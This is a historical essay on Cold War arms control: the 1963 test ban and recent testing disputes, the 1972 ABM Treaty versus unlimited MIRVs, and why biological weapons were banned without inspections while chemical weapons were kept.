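Khrushchev may have wanted the treaty in order to isolate China. The Soviet Union and China were quarreling openly, and a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was meeting Soviet leaders while the test ban talks were under way in Moscow. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, cabled home on 18 July that the quarrel was Khrushchev's "first preoccupation." In the telegram, which the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note* summarizes, Harriman reported that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign,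 so that China would be alone in refusing to cooperate on a subject that stirred strong feelings in poorer countries. If Harriman was right, fear of fallout influenced Khrushchev only because he could use it against China.

Harriman was guessing, however, and called his idea a theory. When he hinted at joint action against the Chinese nuclear program, Khrushchev gave him little encouragement and even argued that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb.

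Kennedy's interest in China is better documented. He feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and his advisers thought a treaty would put pressure on China or at least isolate it. They even considered joint military action with the Soviets if China went ahead with its nuclear program. The Soviets worried that West Germany might get access to nuclear weapons through a proposed NATO fleet. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev in April 1963 that no such force could use the weapons without American consent. West Germany joined the treaty, but it did not address the proposed fleet.

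A better mood between Washington and Moscow also helped. In a speech on 10 June 1963 Kennedy promised the United States wouldn't be the first to resume atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. Harriman and his British colleague saw no point in arguing and said their governments would accept a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The negotiators initialed the text ten days later.

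Fear of fallout explains the contents of the treaty better than its date. If the Cuban missile crisis had been the only motive, the leaders could have chosen one of several other gestures they discussed. Years of protest had made testing the obvious subject, and a ban on atmospheric tests covered the tests people feared most. Protest also helped in the United States, where the treaty was popular and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. But fear of fallout had provided the same reasons for a partial ban since 1959, and the Soviet Union accepted one only after the missile crisis, a failed negotiation over inspectors and a break with China.

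### What the superpowers gave up

The superpowers gave up little by accepting the ban. The totals below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The underground figures for the years up to 1962 are total tests minus atmospheric tests.

| Period | Type of test | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 to 1962 | Atmospheric | 215 | 219 |
| 1945 to 1962 | Underground | 85 | 2 |
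| 1963 | Underground | 47 | 0 |
| From 1964 | Underground | 683 | 494 |

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 521 tests before 1963 and 1,177 after. Of these, Brookings' *Global Nuclear Weapons Tests, 1945-1998* counts 27 American and 116 Soviet explosions as having civilian purposes, such as excavation. Most of the rest served to develop new warheads or study the effects of nuclear explosions. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground testing routine.

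The table also suggests why a partial ban appealed to the Americans first. By the end of 1962 they had tested 85 devices underground, while the Soviets had tested only two. Under such a ban, the Soviet Union would have had to learn a more expensive method almost from scratch, which may be one reason it kept refusing.

American officials disagreed about how much the United States was giving up. Bethe had said in 1958 that the country already had weapons of "every type in every yield". But in April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, argued that it needed tests "in all environments" to achieve or maintain superiority. They accepted the treaty after the White House agreed to their terms on further testing and on better equipment for monitoring the Soviets. So the condition of low military utility held for the civilians who made the decision, but for the Chiefs only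 after they had secured those terms. There was no technological stalemate either, since the Chiefs still expected testing to keep the United States ahead.

Even the ban on fallout was imperfect. In December 1970 an American underground test called Baneberry broke through the surface and sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air. US officials believed that Soviet tests had also caused "technical violations", but the two governments had a gentlemen's agreement not to criticize each other in public, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). Both wanted to keep the treaty and did not let small breaches end it. Meanwhile, the amount of strontium-90 reaching the ground fell by about 95 percent between 1963 and 1970.

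### Why France and China stayed out

France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China hadn't yet tested one. Both called the treaty superpower hypocrisy, understandably, since the countries asking them not to test in the atmosphere had already done so hundreds of times and could afford to continue underground.

China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, fourteen months after the treaty was signed, and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France carried out 50 in all, most of them in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. A CIA official had predicted in October 1962 that China would go ahead whatever Moscow wanted. The treaty failed to stop China, but the historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

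### Nuclear testing since the Cold War

The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. In 1996 both Russia and the United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. It now has 188 signatures and, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), 179 ratifications. But it can't take effect until nine more states ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. A worldwide network of sensors already operates, but the treaty's on-site inspections can't begin until it takes effect.

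In late October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the department doesn't test warheads, and that later statements by senior officials didn't make clear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which both countries deny.

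The American case against China concerns a small tremor near its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. The available seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and nobody has independently confirmed the accusations. The same difficulty with verification stalled the talks after 1958, though the yields now in dispute are much smaller. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The experiment imitated a muffled nuclear explosion, the method of concealment that Teller had warned about, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). The United States and China are also discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according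 to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026).

No state was openly breaking the ban as of October 2026. In November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that testing might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would respond with "adequate measures" (m24.ru, *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире*, 2026). Experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expect that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use them to catch up. The United States has 1,030 tests to learn from and China has 45, so China would probably learn more from a new round. In 1958 Bethe's panel gave Eisenhower much the same reason to stop testing.

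## Why were missile defences limited in 1972 while multiple warheads were not?

On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and are together known as SALT I. In the ABM Treaty, the two countries gave up nearly all defenses against long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but set no limit on how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States was then fitting its missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile send warheads to several targets.

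This makes SALT I a good test of whether technological stalemate matters. The same two governments handled both weapons in the same talks, so a general improvement in relations can't explain why they limited one and not the other. If stalemate matters, both sides should have thought nobody could win a missile defense race, while at least one side expected to gain from MIRVs. That is roughly what happened, but some American officials behind the treaty didn't believe there was a stalemate, and MIRVs were also much harder to verify.

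### Why defense looked futile

The American missile defence system of the mid-1960s, Nike-X, would have had two chances to intercept each incoming warhead. A long-range interceptor called Spartan would set off a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere. A short-range one called Sprint, which could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, would target any warheads that got through. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy Nike-X, so the condition of low military utility wasn't met. Late in 1966, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara advised against using it to protect cities from a Soviet attack in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*.

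He had several technical doubts. Above the atmosphere, light decoys travel alongside heavy warheads. Air resistance separates them lower down, but a defender who waits until then can protect only a small area, about 25 miles in radius for a Sprint battery. The attacker could explode warheads on the ground outside that area and let the wind carry the fallout in. Nuclear explosions at high altitude, including the defender's own, would also blind the radars. Neither country had done many tests at those heights, and the 1963 test ban ruled out more.

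The arithmetic also favored the attacker. Suppose the attacker has 100 missiles, the defender wants fewer than ten warheads to get through, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target. If the defender fires two interceptors at each warhead, and one miss doesn't make another more likely, the chance that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent.

| Load on each of 100 missiles | Objects to shoot at | Interceptors per object | Interceptors needed | Warheads expected to get through |
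|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 warhead | 100 | 2 | 200 | 9 |
| 3 warheads | 300 | 3 | 900 | 8 |
| 3 warheads and 3 convincing decoys | 600 | 3 | 1,800 | 8 |

If the attacker adds 200 warheads, the defender has to add 700 interceptors, and spends more than the attacker unless an interceptor costs less than two-sevenths as much as a warhead. If the attacker also uses decoys, an interceptor has to cost less than an eighth as much as a warhead, not counting the price of the decoys. The interceptor's cost includes its share of the radars, which made up most of the cost of Nike-X.

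McNamara's staff did a more elaborate version of this calculation for a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack in 1976. In the table, the Soviet Union responds by adding mobile long-range missiles.

| Nike-X deployment | Cost to build | US deaths with no Soviet response | Soviet missiles added | US deaths after the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 million | None | 100 million |
| Light defense, with extra protection for 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 200 | 90 million |
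| Heavier defense, with extra protection for 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 650 | 75 million |

McNamara concluded that the damage would not fall "in any meaningful sense," which is an odd description given that, by his own figures, the heavier defense would still have saved 25 million lives. His stronger argument was that the Soviets were virtually certain to respond, which would leave both countries poorer and no safer.

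The offense's cost advantage was shrinking, however. Kitchen (1966), a State Department analysis of McNamara's plans, noted that some estimates five years earlier had put it at 100 to 1. In 1965 the Pentagon had put it at between 2 and 4 to 1, and the new estimate was that costs were about equal under some conditions. The Soviets would now have to spend heavily to protect their added missiles from increasingly accurate American ones. McNamara's figures also depended on how many American deaths the Soviets thought they had to threaten. They would have to spend 25 cents for every dollar of American defense to threaten 22 million deaths, and $1.67 to threaten 66 million.

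So the argument that missile defences were futile rested less on their cost than on a prediction that the Soviet Union would spend whatever it took to keep its ability to retaliate. McNamara was just as determined to keep the American ability to retaliate. In *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967), he said that the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, could kill over a third of its people and destroy half its industry.

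### Kosygin, the Senate and Safeguard

The Soviets weren't persuaded at first. They were already building a missile defense around Moscow when President Lyndon Johnson and McNamara met Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. According to Read's summary, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin blamed world tension on offensive weapons, not defenses. He said he was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper, and he objected to this "commercial approach." He would only consider limiting offense and defense together, and he wanted to discuss Vietnam and the Middle East first.

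That September McNamara warned in public that a heavy American missile defense would push the Soviets to build enough missiles to cancel it. In the same speech, reproduced in University of Toronto Libraries' *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*, he announced a lighter defense against China. Defense looked futile against a large arsenal that could grow in response, but not against a small one. China had no long-range missiles yet, and his 1966 memo had estimated that a light defense would cut American deaths from 10 million to 1 million if China attacked with 75 of them.

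Nixon, who took office in 1969, had promised voters he would restore American superiority. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed a system called Safeguard with a dozen sites across the country. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on paying for the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer disputes that the treaty grew out of a shared belief in stalemate. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, held a similar belief. They thought missile defenses would upset the nuclear balance and wanted to stop them. But Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviets could build. They accepted strict limits because the Senate fight convinced them that Congress wouldn't fund more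 than two sites, and they didn't want the Soviets to build more.

Laird and Packard's later actions support Maurer's interpretation. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviets immediately accepted low limits in principle. That summer Congress seemed more willing to fund the defence of missile fields, and Laird and Packard came to regret the offer. In 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for one Soviet site. It later proposed that the United States place thousands of small interceptors beside its missile silos while the Soviets could still defend only Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, decided that the Soviets would accept only equal limits.

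Maurer also describes a third group, people who wanted nuclear disarmament and valued the treaty because they thought deep cuts in missiles would be possible only if neither side had a defense against them. This group had embraced the treaty by the 1980s, which helps explain why it lasted but not why the two governments signed it. The 1972 bargain was between people who wanted permanent stability and people who hoped to gain an advantage later.

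Laird and Packard's confidence is evidence against a true stalemate, but they didn't speak for the whole government, and they didn't expect Congress to let them try soon. The stalemate was as much about politics in Washington as about technology. Soviet motives are harder to determine. In December 1970 Moscow formally offered a treaty on defenses alone. *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) connects the offer to the Soviet wish to continue modernizing its missiles. The Soviets may have come to agree with McNamara, or they may have feared, as Laird hoped, that they would lose a race in electronics.

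### The terms of the treaty

The treaty banned nationwide missile defenses. Each side could have one site around its capital and another around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each, according to NTI. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they couldn't merge into a regional defense, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). New early-warning radars had to be on each country's borders and face outward. The treaty also banned defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. A 1974 protocol cut the two permitted sites to one.

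Each side would verify the other's compliance by its own national technical means and promised not to interfere with the other's. Maurer notes that a complete ban would have been easier to verify, because any test of an interceptor would have been a violation. Because the treaty allowed limited sites and tests, the negotiators had to define which radars and missiles counted. Laird and Packard accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that American testing could continue. Their side also preserved the freedom to research new kinds of defense and won a clause allowing either party to withdraw if its "supreme interests" were in danger.

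The United States finished its one permitted missile defense site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months because it didn't seem worth running at the time.

### How multiple warheads escaped

MIRVs were an obvious answer to missile defense, and the United States planned them as a precaution before the Soviets had much of a defense to overcome. In another *Draft Memorandum* to Johnson in 1966, McNamara recommended putting them on the Poseidon submarine missile and on 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos. Each Minuteman III would carry three warheads and each Poseidon up to 14. Kitchen calculated that this would raise the number of American missile warheads from about 1,400 to over 4,000 by 1972 without adding launchers.

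Kitchen also saw the danger that if one missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, both sides would have a reason to fire first. The United States had said it wanted the Soviets to have well-protected missiles that they wouldn't need to launch in a panic, but it was now building the means to destroy those missiles. McNamara worried that the Soviets could do the same to American missiles. In his worst case, Soviet MIRVs and more accurate missiles would leave only 90 of the 1,000 Minutemen intact after a surprise attack in 1974.

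Fear of Soviet MIRVs gave the United States a reason to seek a ban before both sides had them. But the United States was ahead, having begun flight tests in August 1968, more than a year before the talks opened, while the Soviets had tested nothing comparable. Time reported before the talks that Smith wanted them to take up a ban on MIRV tests first, while the Pentagon wanted to continue. Nixon and Kissinger rejected a complete ban on testing and deployment.

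The American proposal on MIRVs required on-site inspection and didn't prohibit production. The Americans could have manufactured a design they had already tested, while the Soviets could never have tested one. In April 1970 the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov argued for a ban on producing multiple warheads, according to the National Security Archive's *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973). A member of the American delegation told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the delegation asked Washington for permission to add a production ban to its proposal, and that Washington refused. He also said that senior Soviet officials later told him they believed their government would have accepted a test ban, even with the Americans ahead. Kissinger didn't believe this. Because Washington refused, the Soviet response was never tested, and secondhand recollections can't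 establish what it would have been.

Verification was also a problem. Satellites could photograph a silo but couldn't count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. Potter (1977) described a common assumption that only a radiation detector held close to the missile could show with confidence whether a country had dismantled its MIRVs. Neither superpower was likely to let the other's inspectors do that.

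But flight tests were much easier to see than warheads. McNamara had estimated that the United States could detect Soviet MIRV tests perhaps two years before the weapon was ready. A test ban could therefore have worked without inspectors before either side finished testing. Once the Americans had a proven design, a test ban offered the Soviets much less protection. The difficulty of counting warheads explains why a ban became so hard after about 1970, but the American lead better explains why Washington let the earlier chance pass.

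The lead didn't last. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, on missiles that could lift heavier loads than most American ones, and in 1977 Potter described both forces as extensive. Kieninger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, calls the policy Nixon and Kissinger's "MIRV mistake."

### What satellites could count

SALT I was also a deal without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman compare it with a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defenses that the United States proposed in 1964. The freeze would have required extensive on-site inspections, which the Soviets refused. American officials privately concluded that letting inspectors into certain weapons plants would not be in the American interest, but that without such access they couldn't tell whether the Soviets were complying.

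During SALT, the United States dropped its demand for inspectors and relied on satellites. Coe and Vaynman point out that the negotiators also shifted to limiting launchers, because satellites could reliably see silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes of the 1964 freeze proposal and SALT I to the launch of American spy satellites between the two negotiations. They misdate SALT I to 1979, which makes the gap fifteen years instead of eight. But the first successful American spy satellite returned its film in 1960, before the freeze proposal, so the difference must have come from better satellites, or from the more distinctive missiles that Vaynman and Volpe point to.

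The Soviets also had a simpler reason to reject a freeze in 1964. It would have kept them well behind the Americans, as Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote. During the SALT I years, Soviet land-based long-range missiles grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, while the Americans stayed at 1,054. Because better monitoring and Soviet parity arrived together, this comparison can't separate their effects. It does show convincingly that the available monitoring influenced what the agreement limited.

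Counting launchers rather than warheads suited the United States because a Poseidon missile with 14 warheads counted the same as a missile with one. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based long-range missiles against 1,054 American ones. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office attributes the difference to American advantages in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy. A MIRV ban would have removed one of the advantages that made the unequal numbers acceptable in Washington.

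### Does the restraint end when the belief ends?

President Ronald Reagan openly rejected the idea that defense was futile. In 1983 he launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program on missile defenses, including lasers and weapons in space. His officials argued that the treaty's wording allowed tests of some of these technologies. But Maurer writes that the technologies weren't ready to test or deploy. With nothing new to deploy, Reagan's belief in defense wasn't enough to end the treaty, which was still in place when he left office.

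By the late 1990s many American conservatives thought missile defence technology was ready, and they worried about countries with a few missiles, such as North Korea. President Bill Clinton tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

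The treaty ended because a third country had made a small defense seem worthwhile to the United States, as China had for McNamara in 1967. It did not end simply because the United States stopped believing in the stalemate with Russia. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect the country from long-range missiles. That was fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at a single site, though the treaty had prohibited a national defense of any size. These interceptors could do very little against Russia's arsenal. A restraint between two rivals can therefore end even while both still think they are deadlocked.

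Maurer sees the withdrawal as close to what Laird's side had intended all along. The treaty had held back Soviet and Russian defenses for thirty years while American research continued, and the United States left when it wanted to build defenses of its own. This suggests that a restraint based on stalemate lasts only as long as the less convinced side finds waiting useful.

The day after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but never took effect. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new weapons designed to get past American defenses, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a hypersonic glider, and linked them to the American withdrawal. China has built roughly 300 new missile silos since about 2020. American missile defense is one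 plausible reason, though probably not the only one.

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much more ambitious defense, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. It is supposed to include interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty had banned. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion and said the system would be working before his term ends in January 2029. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that month that space interceptors capable of stopping one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years. Russia and China jointly called the program destabilizing. They can respond with more missiles and more warheads on each, as McNamara in 1966 expected the Soviets to do. No treaty has limited how many Russia deploys since New START expired, and China has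 never been under such a limit.

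## Why were biological weapons banned without inspections and chemical weapons only with them?

In June 1925 governments meeting in Geneva signed a protocol against using poison gas in war. At Poland's suggestion they extended it to "bacteriological methods of warfare." Diplomats usually treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject for the next four decades, then separated them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the possession of germ weapons but has no inspectors. Negotiators needed another two decades to finish the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a permanent inspectorate.

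Comparing biological and chemical weapons is a good test of whether low military utility leads to restraint. Both were under the same prohibition and had the same reputation for cruelty, so neither factor can explain why states gave up biological weapons so much sooner. If utility matters, we would expect officials to have valued germ weapons less than gas before 1972 and to have lost interest in gas before 1993. American officials more or less followed this pattern. The Soviet Union fits less well, because it signed the biological ban and then secretly expanded the largest germ weapons program in history.

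### Why armies held back from gas

The main armies on the Western Front all used gas after the German chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915. By common estimates, gas killed about 90,000 of the roughly nine million soldiers who died in the war, and injured more than a million others. Masks and training soon made it less deadly, and it did not win the war for either side.

Many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so the Geneva Protocol amounted to a promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first. The United States signed it but didn't ratify it for fifty years.

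In the Second World War both sides had large stocks of gas. Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps, but Germany and the Allies didn't use it against each other in battle. President Franklin Roosevelt opposed using chemical weapons except as a deterrent, yet oversaw the largest expansion of their production in American history, as Mauroni (2014) notes in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a collection of declassified documents. Japan used gas and germs in China.

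General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Richard Nixon in 1969 that no country had ever started chemical warfare against an enemy that also had chemical weapons. Italy had used gas in East Africa in the 1930s and Egypt had used it in Yemen in the 1960s, both against people who couldn't retaliate in kind. Wheeler was arguing for keeping American gas, so he had a reason to stress deterrence, but the pattern suggests that fear of retaliation did more than revulsion to prevent the use of gas. If revulsion had been the main restraint, it should have protected Ethiopians and Chinese too, unless people felt it only for some victims.

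### What Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons could do

Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of biological and chemical weapons in April 1969 because he expected public criticism to grow, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). American troops were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and a nerve gas test in Utah the year before had apparently killed thousands of sheep.

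Large US field trials in the 1960s suggested that a biological attack could infect people over a very wide area. Some trials used live agents and caged animals, and others used supposedly harmless substitutes in American cities. In October 1969, National Security Council staff wrote that a small amount of an agent could cause infection across hundreds of square miles, but that the effects were hard to predict and hard to confine, even within a large target area.

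Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, chaired a meeting of officials from several agencies on 30 October to discuss the options. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), record that the Joint Chiefs, represented by Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, wanted to keep a full capability, including lethal agents, and that almost everyone else wanted to keep only research, with just enough offensive work to know what to defend against.

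Kissinger summarized the case against lethal germ weapons by saying that a government would need time to realize it had been attacked, more time to organize a reply, and still more before the reply made anyone ill. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, later estimated two weeks for the disease to incubate and another two to retaliate. The United States could do far more damage in a few hours with nuclear weapons.

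Vannoy offered a few situations in which germs might still help. One was the invasion of an island, where an incapacitating agent would give the defenders a high fever within two to four days. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, replied that there was little data on how well this would work. Vannoy also mentioned Western Europe, where commanders might want less destruction than nuclear weapons would cause. When Kissinger asked whether an epidemic there might spread to Eastern Europe, Vannoy said that the population "could be prepared." His best argument was that if the superpowers ever agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union might have a strong biological arsenal that the United States couldn't match.

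Wheeler made the Chiefs' case to Nixon on 18 November. He argued that the program was cheap, at about $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days, but if the government closed it, reopening would take two or three years. Without germ weapons, the United States could answer a biological attack only with nuclear weapons or a massive conventional response. But later in the same meeting he said that the Chiefs didn't "feel as strongly about BW as about CW" and could accept a small defensive program.

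This is good evidence of low military utility by the standard this comparison requires. It comes from secret discussions before the treaty, and from the armed forces as well as civilians. The officials doubted that killing people with germs would achieve anything the United States couldn't already achieve with its other weapons. Council staff concluded that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility."

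On 25 November Nixon renounced all biological warfare, limited research to defense and ordered plans for destroying the stocks. In public his emphasis was different. He warned of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and of global epidemics. The difficulty of controlling biological weapons made them less useful to the military and gave ordinary people a reason to fear them. A similar concern about control comes up in arguments about advanced AI.

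### A cheap weapon that others could copy

A nuclear power may have another reason to renounce biological weapons. They are relatively cheap, and weaker states could use them to threaten countries they could never match in conventional weapons. Further US efforts to make them work would teach other countries how to do the same and make the weapons more respectable. On 30 October, Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could. According to the staff summary, virtually any industrial nation could produce the agents.

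Officials clearly understood the danger that weaker states would copy the United States, but the better documented reason for the decision is that the nuclear deterrent made biological weapons redundant. When Kissinger set out the arguments for Nixon on 17 November, he listed the nuclear deterrent, the uncertain effects of the weapons, the risk of escalation and the value of defensive research. He didn't mention weaker states copying the United States.

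Politics mattered too. Council staff called the political costs of keeping a full germ arsenal "unacceptable", and Laird told Kissinger by telephone that biological warfare couldn't "be supported by anyone." Matthew Meselson, a biologist and former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, had sent him studies on the weapons' high risks and limited use. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Lyndon Johnson could never have managed it. By giving up a weapon that few people in the government wanted, Nixon could easily look like a peacemaker during an unpopular war.

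### Why Nixon kept nerve gas

The order itself, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced only the first use of chemical weapons and kept them for deterrence and retaliation, though Wampler describes the decision as ending the chemical program too. The table compares biological and chemical weapons as officials saw them that autumn, using figures from Council staff and from the minutes that Mauroni reproduces.

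| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| How soon they take effect | Days or weeks | Very quickly, for nerve agents |
| Amount needed | Small | Large |
| Protecting troops | Easier | Harder, because a mask isn't enough without heavy clothing |
| US stock of lethal agents | Pounds rather than tons | About 30,000 tons |
| Main military purpose | Killing civilians, which nuclear weapons could already do | Replying to a gas attack and forcing the attacker into masks and suits too |
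| Nixon's decision | Destroy | Keep for retaliation |

The important argument is about protective masks and suits, which make soldiers slow, hot and clumsy. If only one side has gas, only its enemy has to fight in them. Gas could therefore give that side an advantage in battle even if it killed few people, which a germ weapon that took a week to work could not do.

Chemical weapons had a military use in 1969, which Laird, the Joint Chiefs and DuBridge all defended but others disputed. Vannoy said that an adequate capability meant eight tons of agent per division per day. When Kissinger asked what that was for, he was told it was to destroy the Warsaw Pact's forces, in combination with conventional weapons. Kissinger found it "inconceivable" that the United States would rely on chemical weapons if attacked in Western Europe. A CIA official added that tactical nuclear weapons were displacing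 gas in Soviet exercises.

Laird wanted the two weapons kept apart for this reason. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, he was telling his staff that summer to stop using the term "CBW", which lumped them together. He explained to Nixon that people who opposed biological warfare also turned against chemical warfare, and that the United States needed chemical weapons for deterrence. Laird pushed harder than anyone to renounce biological weapons, partly to protect chemical ones. But Mauroni writes that Congress failed to make the distinction, and that the plan to modernize chemical weapons ran into severe trouble as a result.

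### A ban that nobody could check

In 1969, Britain proposed a separate convention on biological weapons. Its draft included no routine inspections, but it allowed United Nations bodies to investigate complaints. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, without international inspection of either.

American officials knew they couldn't verify a ban. Vannoy told the October meeting that without on-site inspection the United States had "zero capability" of finding out whether a country could produce germ weapons, and the CIA's representative agreed. Kissinger added that only an obtrusive inspection could show whether a plant was making biological weapons at all, let alone whether the purpose was offensive or defensive. He asked whether such inspections would bother the United States, and Ronald Spiers of the State Department said there would be "complications."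 In his memo to Nixon, Kissinger reported that nobody favored accepting the British draft as it stood, and that some officials feared it would weaken their resistance to unverifiable promises elsewhere.

Two and a half years later the United States signed a convention with even weaker checks. The verification condition, as defined here, was not met, since the government signed despite its experts' warnings.

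Officials had already worked out in October 1969 why a ban without inspections might be acceptable. William Cargo of the State Department said that verification would matter less if the United States limited itself to research. His colleague Richard Pedersen agreed that once the country had given up the weapons on its own, it could support a treaty for whatever benefit it brought. The United States would gain if the Soviets obeyed the treaty. If they cheated, it would be no worse off than under Nixon's decision alone, and it would still have its nuclear weapons.

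Coe and Vaynman's model leads to the same answer. With the made-up numbers used earlier for a slow weapon, a deal needs detection of 0.24 if the weapon is worth 4.5 to the cheater, and no detection if it is worth about 2.5 or less. In the model, however, everyone finds out when a forbidden weapon works. A battleship or a nuclear test is hard to miss, but a state can perfect a germ weapon without anyone outside noticing. A state that never expects discovery has nothing to lose except the cost of the program, so it will comply only if it doesn't think the weapon is worth the money.

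In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a combined treaty. The resulting convention let states complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members each had a veto. States signed it in April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975.

### The program the Soviet Union kept

Around the time it joined the convention, the Soviet Union built Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories and factories. These sites did some real pharmaceutical work, which provided good cover for weapons work. According to *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025), the whole Soviet biological weapons effort employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than sixty years. Most other countries' programs had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon, but Cross and Carus believe the Soviet program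 did produce one.

Western intelligence agencies badly underestimated the Soviet program. A former head of the US National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. The agencies had a large clue in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American diplomats protested and asked for an explanation, but the convention gave them no right to inspect the site. The truth came out only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989 and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992. Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, before Western inspectors had seen the Russian military laboratories.

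Wampler suggests that the Soviet Union kept biological weapons, which the Americans thought useless, because it didn't believe the Americans had given them up. A retired American general had claimed in 1964 that germs could halt a Soviet attack on Western Europe, and the United States still did secret defensive research. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept a small store of agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. But the Soviet build-up was already under way by then, so the discovery can only have confirmed what Soviet leaders already suspected.

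The Soviets may also have seen more use for biological weapons than Kissinger did. Cross and Carus caution against assuming so, because there is so little evidence of a Soviet doctrine for using them in battle that there may not have been one. They think internal politics and bureaucracy, along with fear of rivals, did much to drive the big programs. A huge institution may have kept itself going without any general having a clear plan for using the weapons it made.

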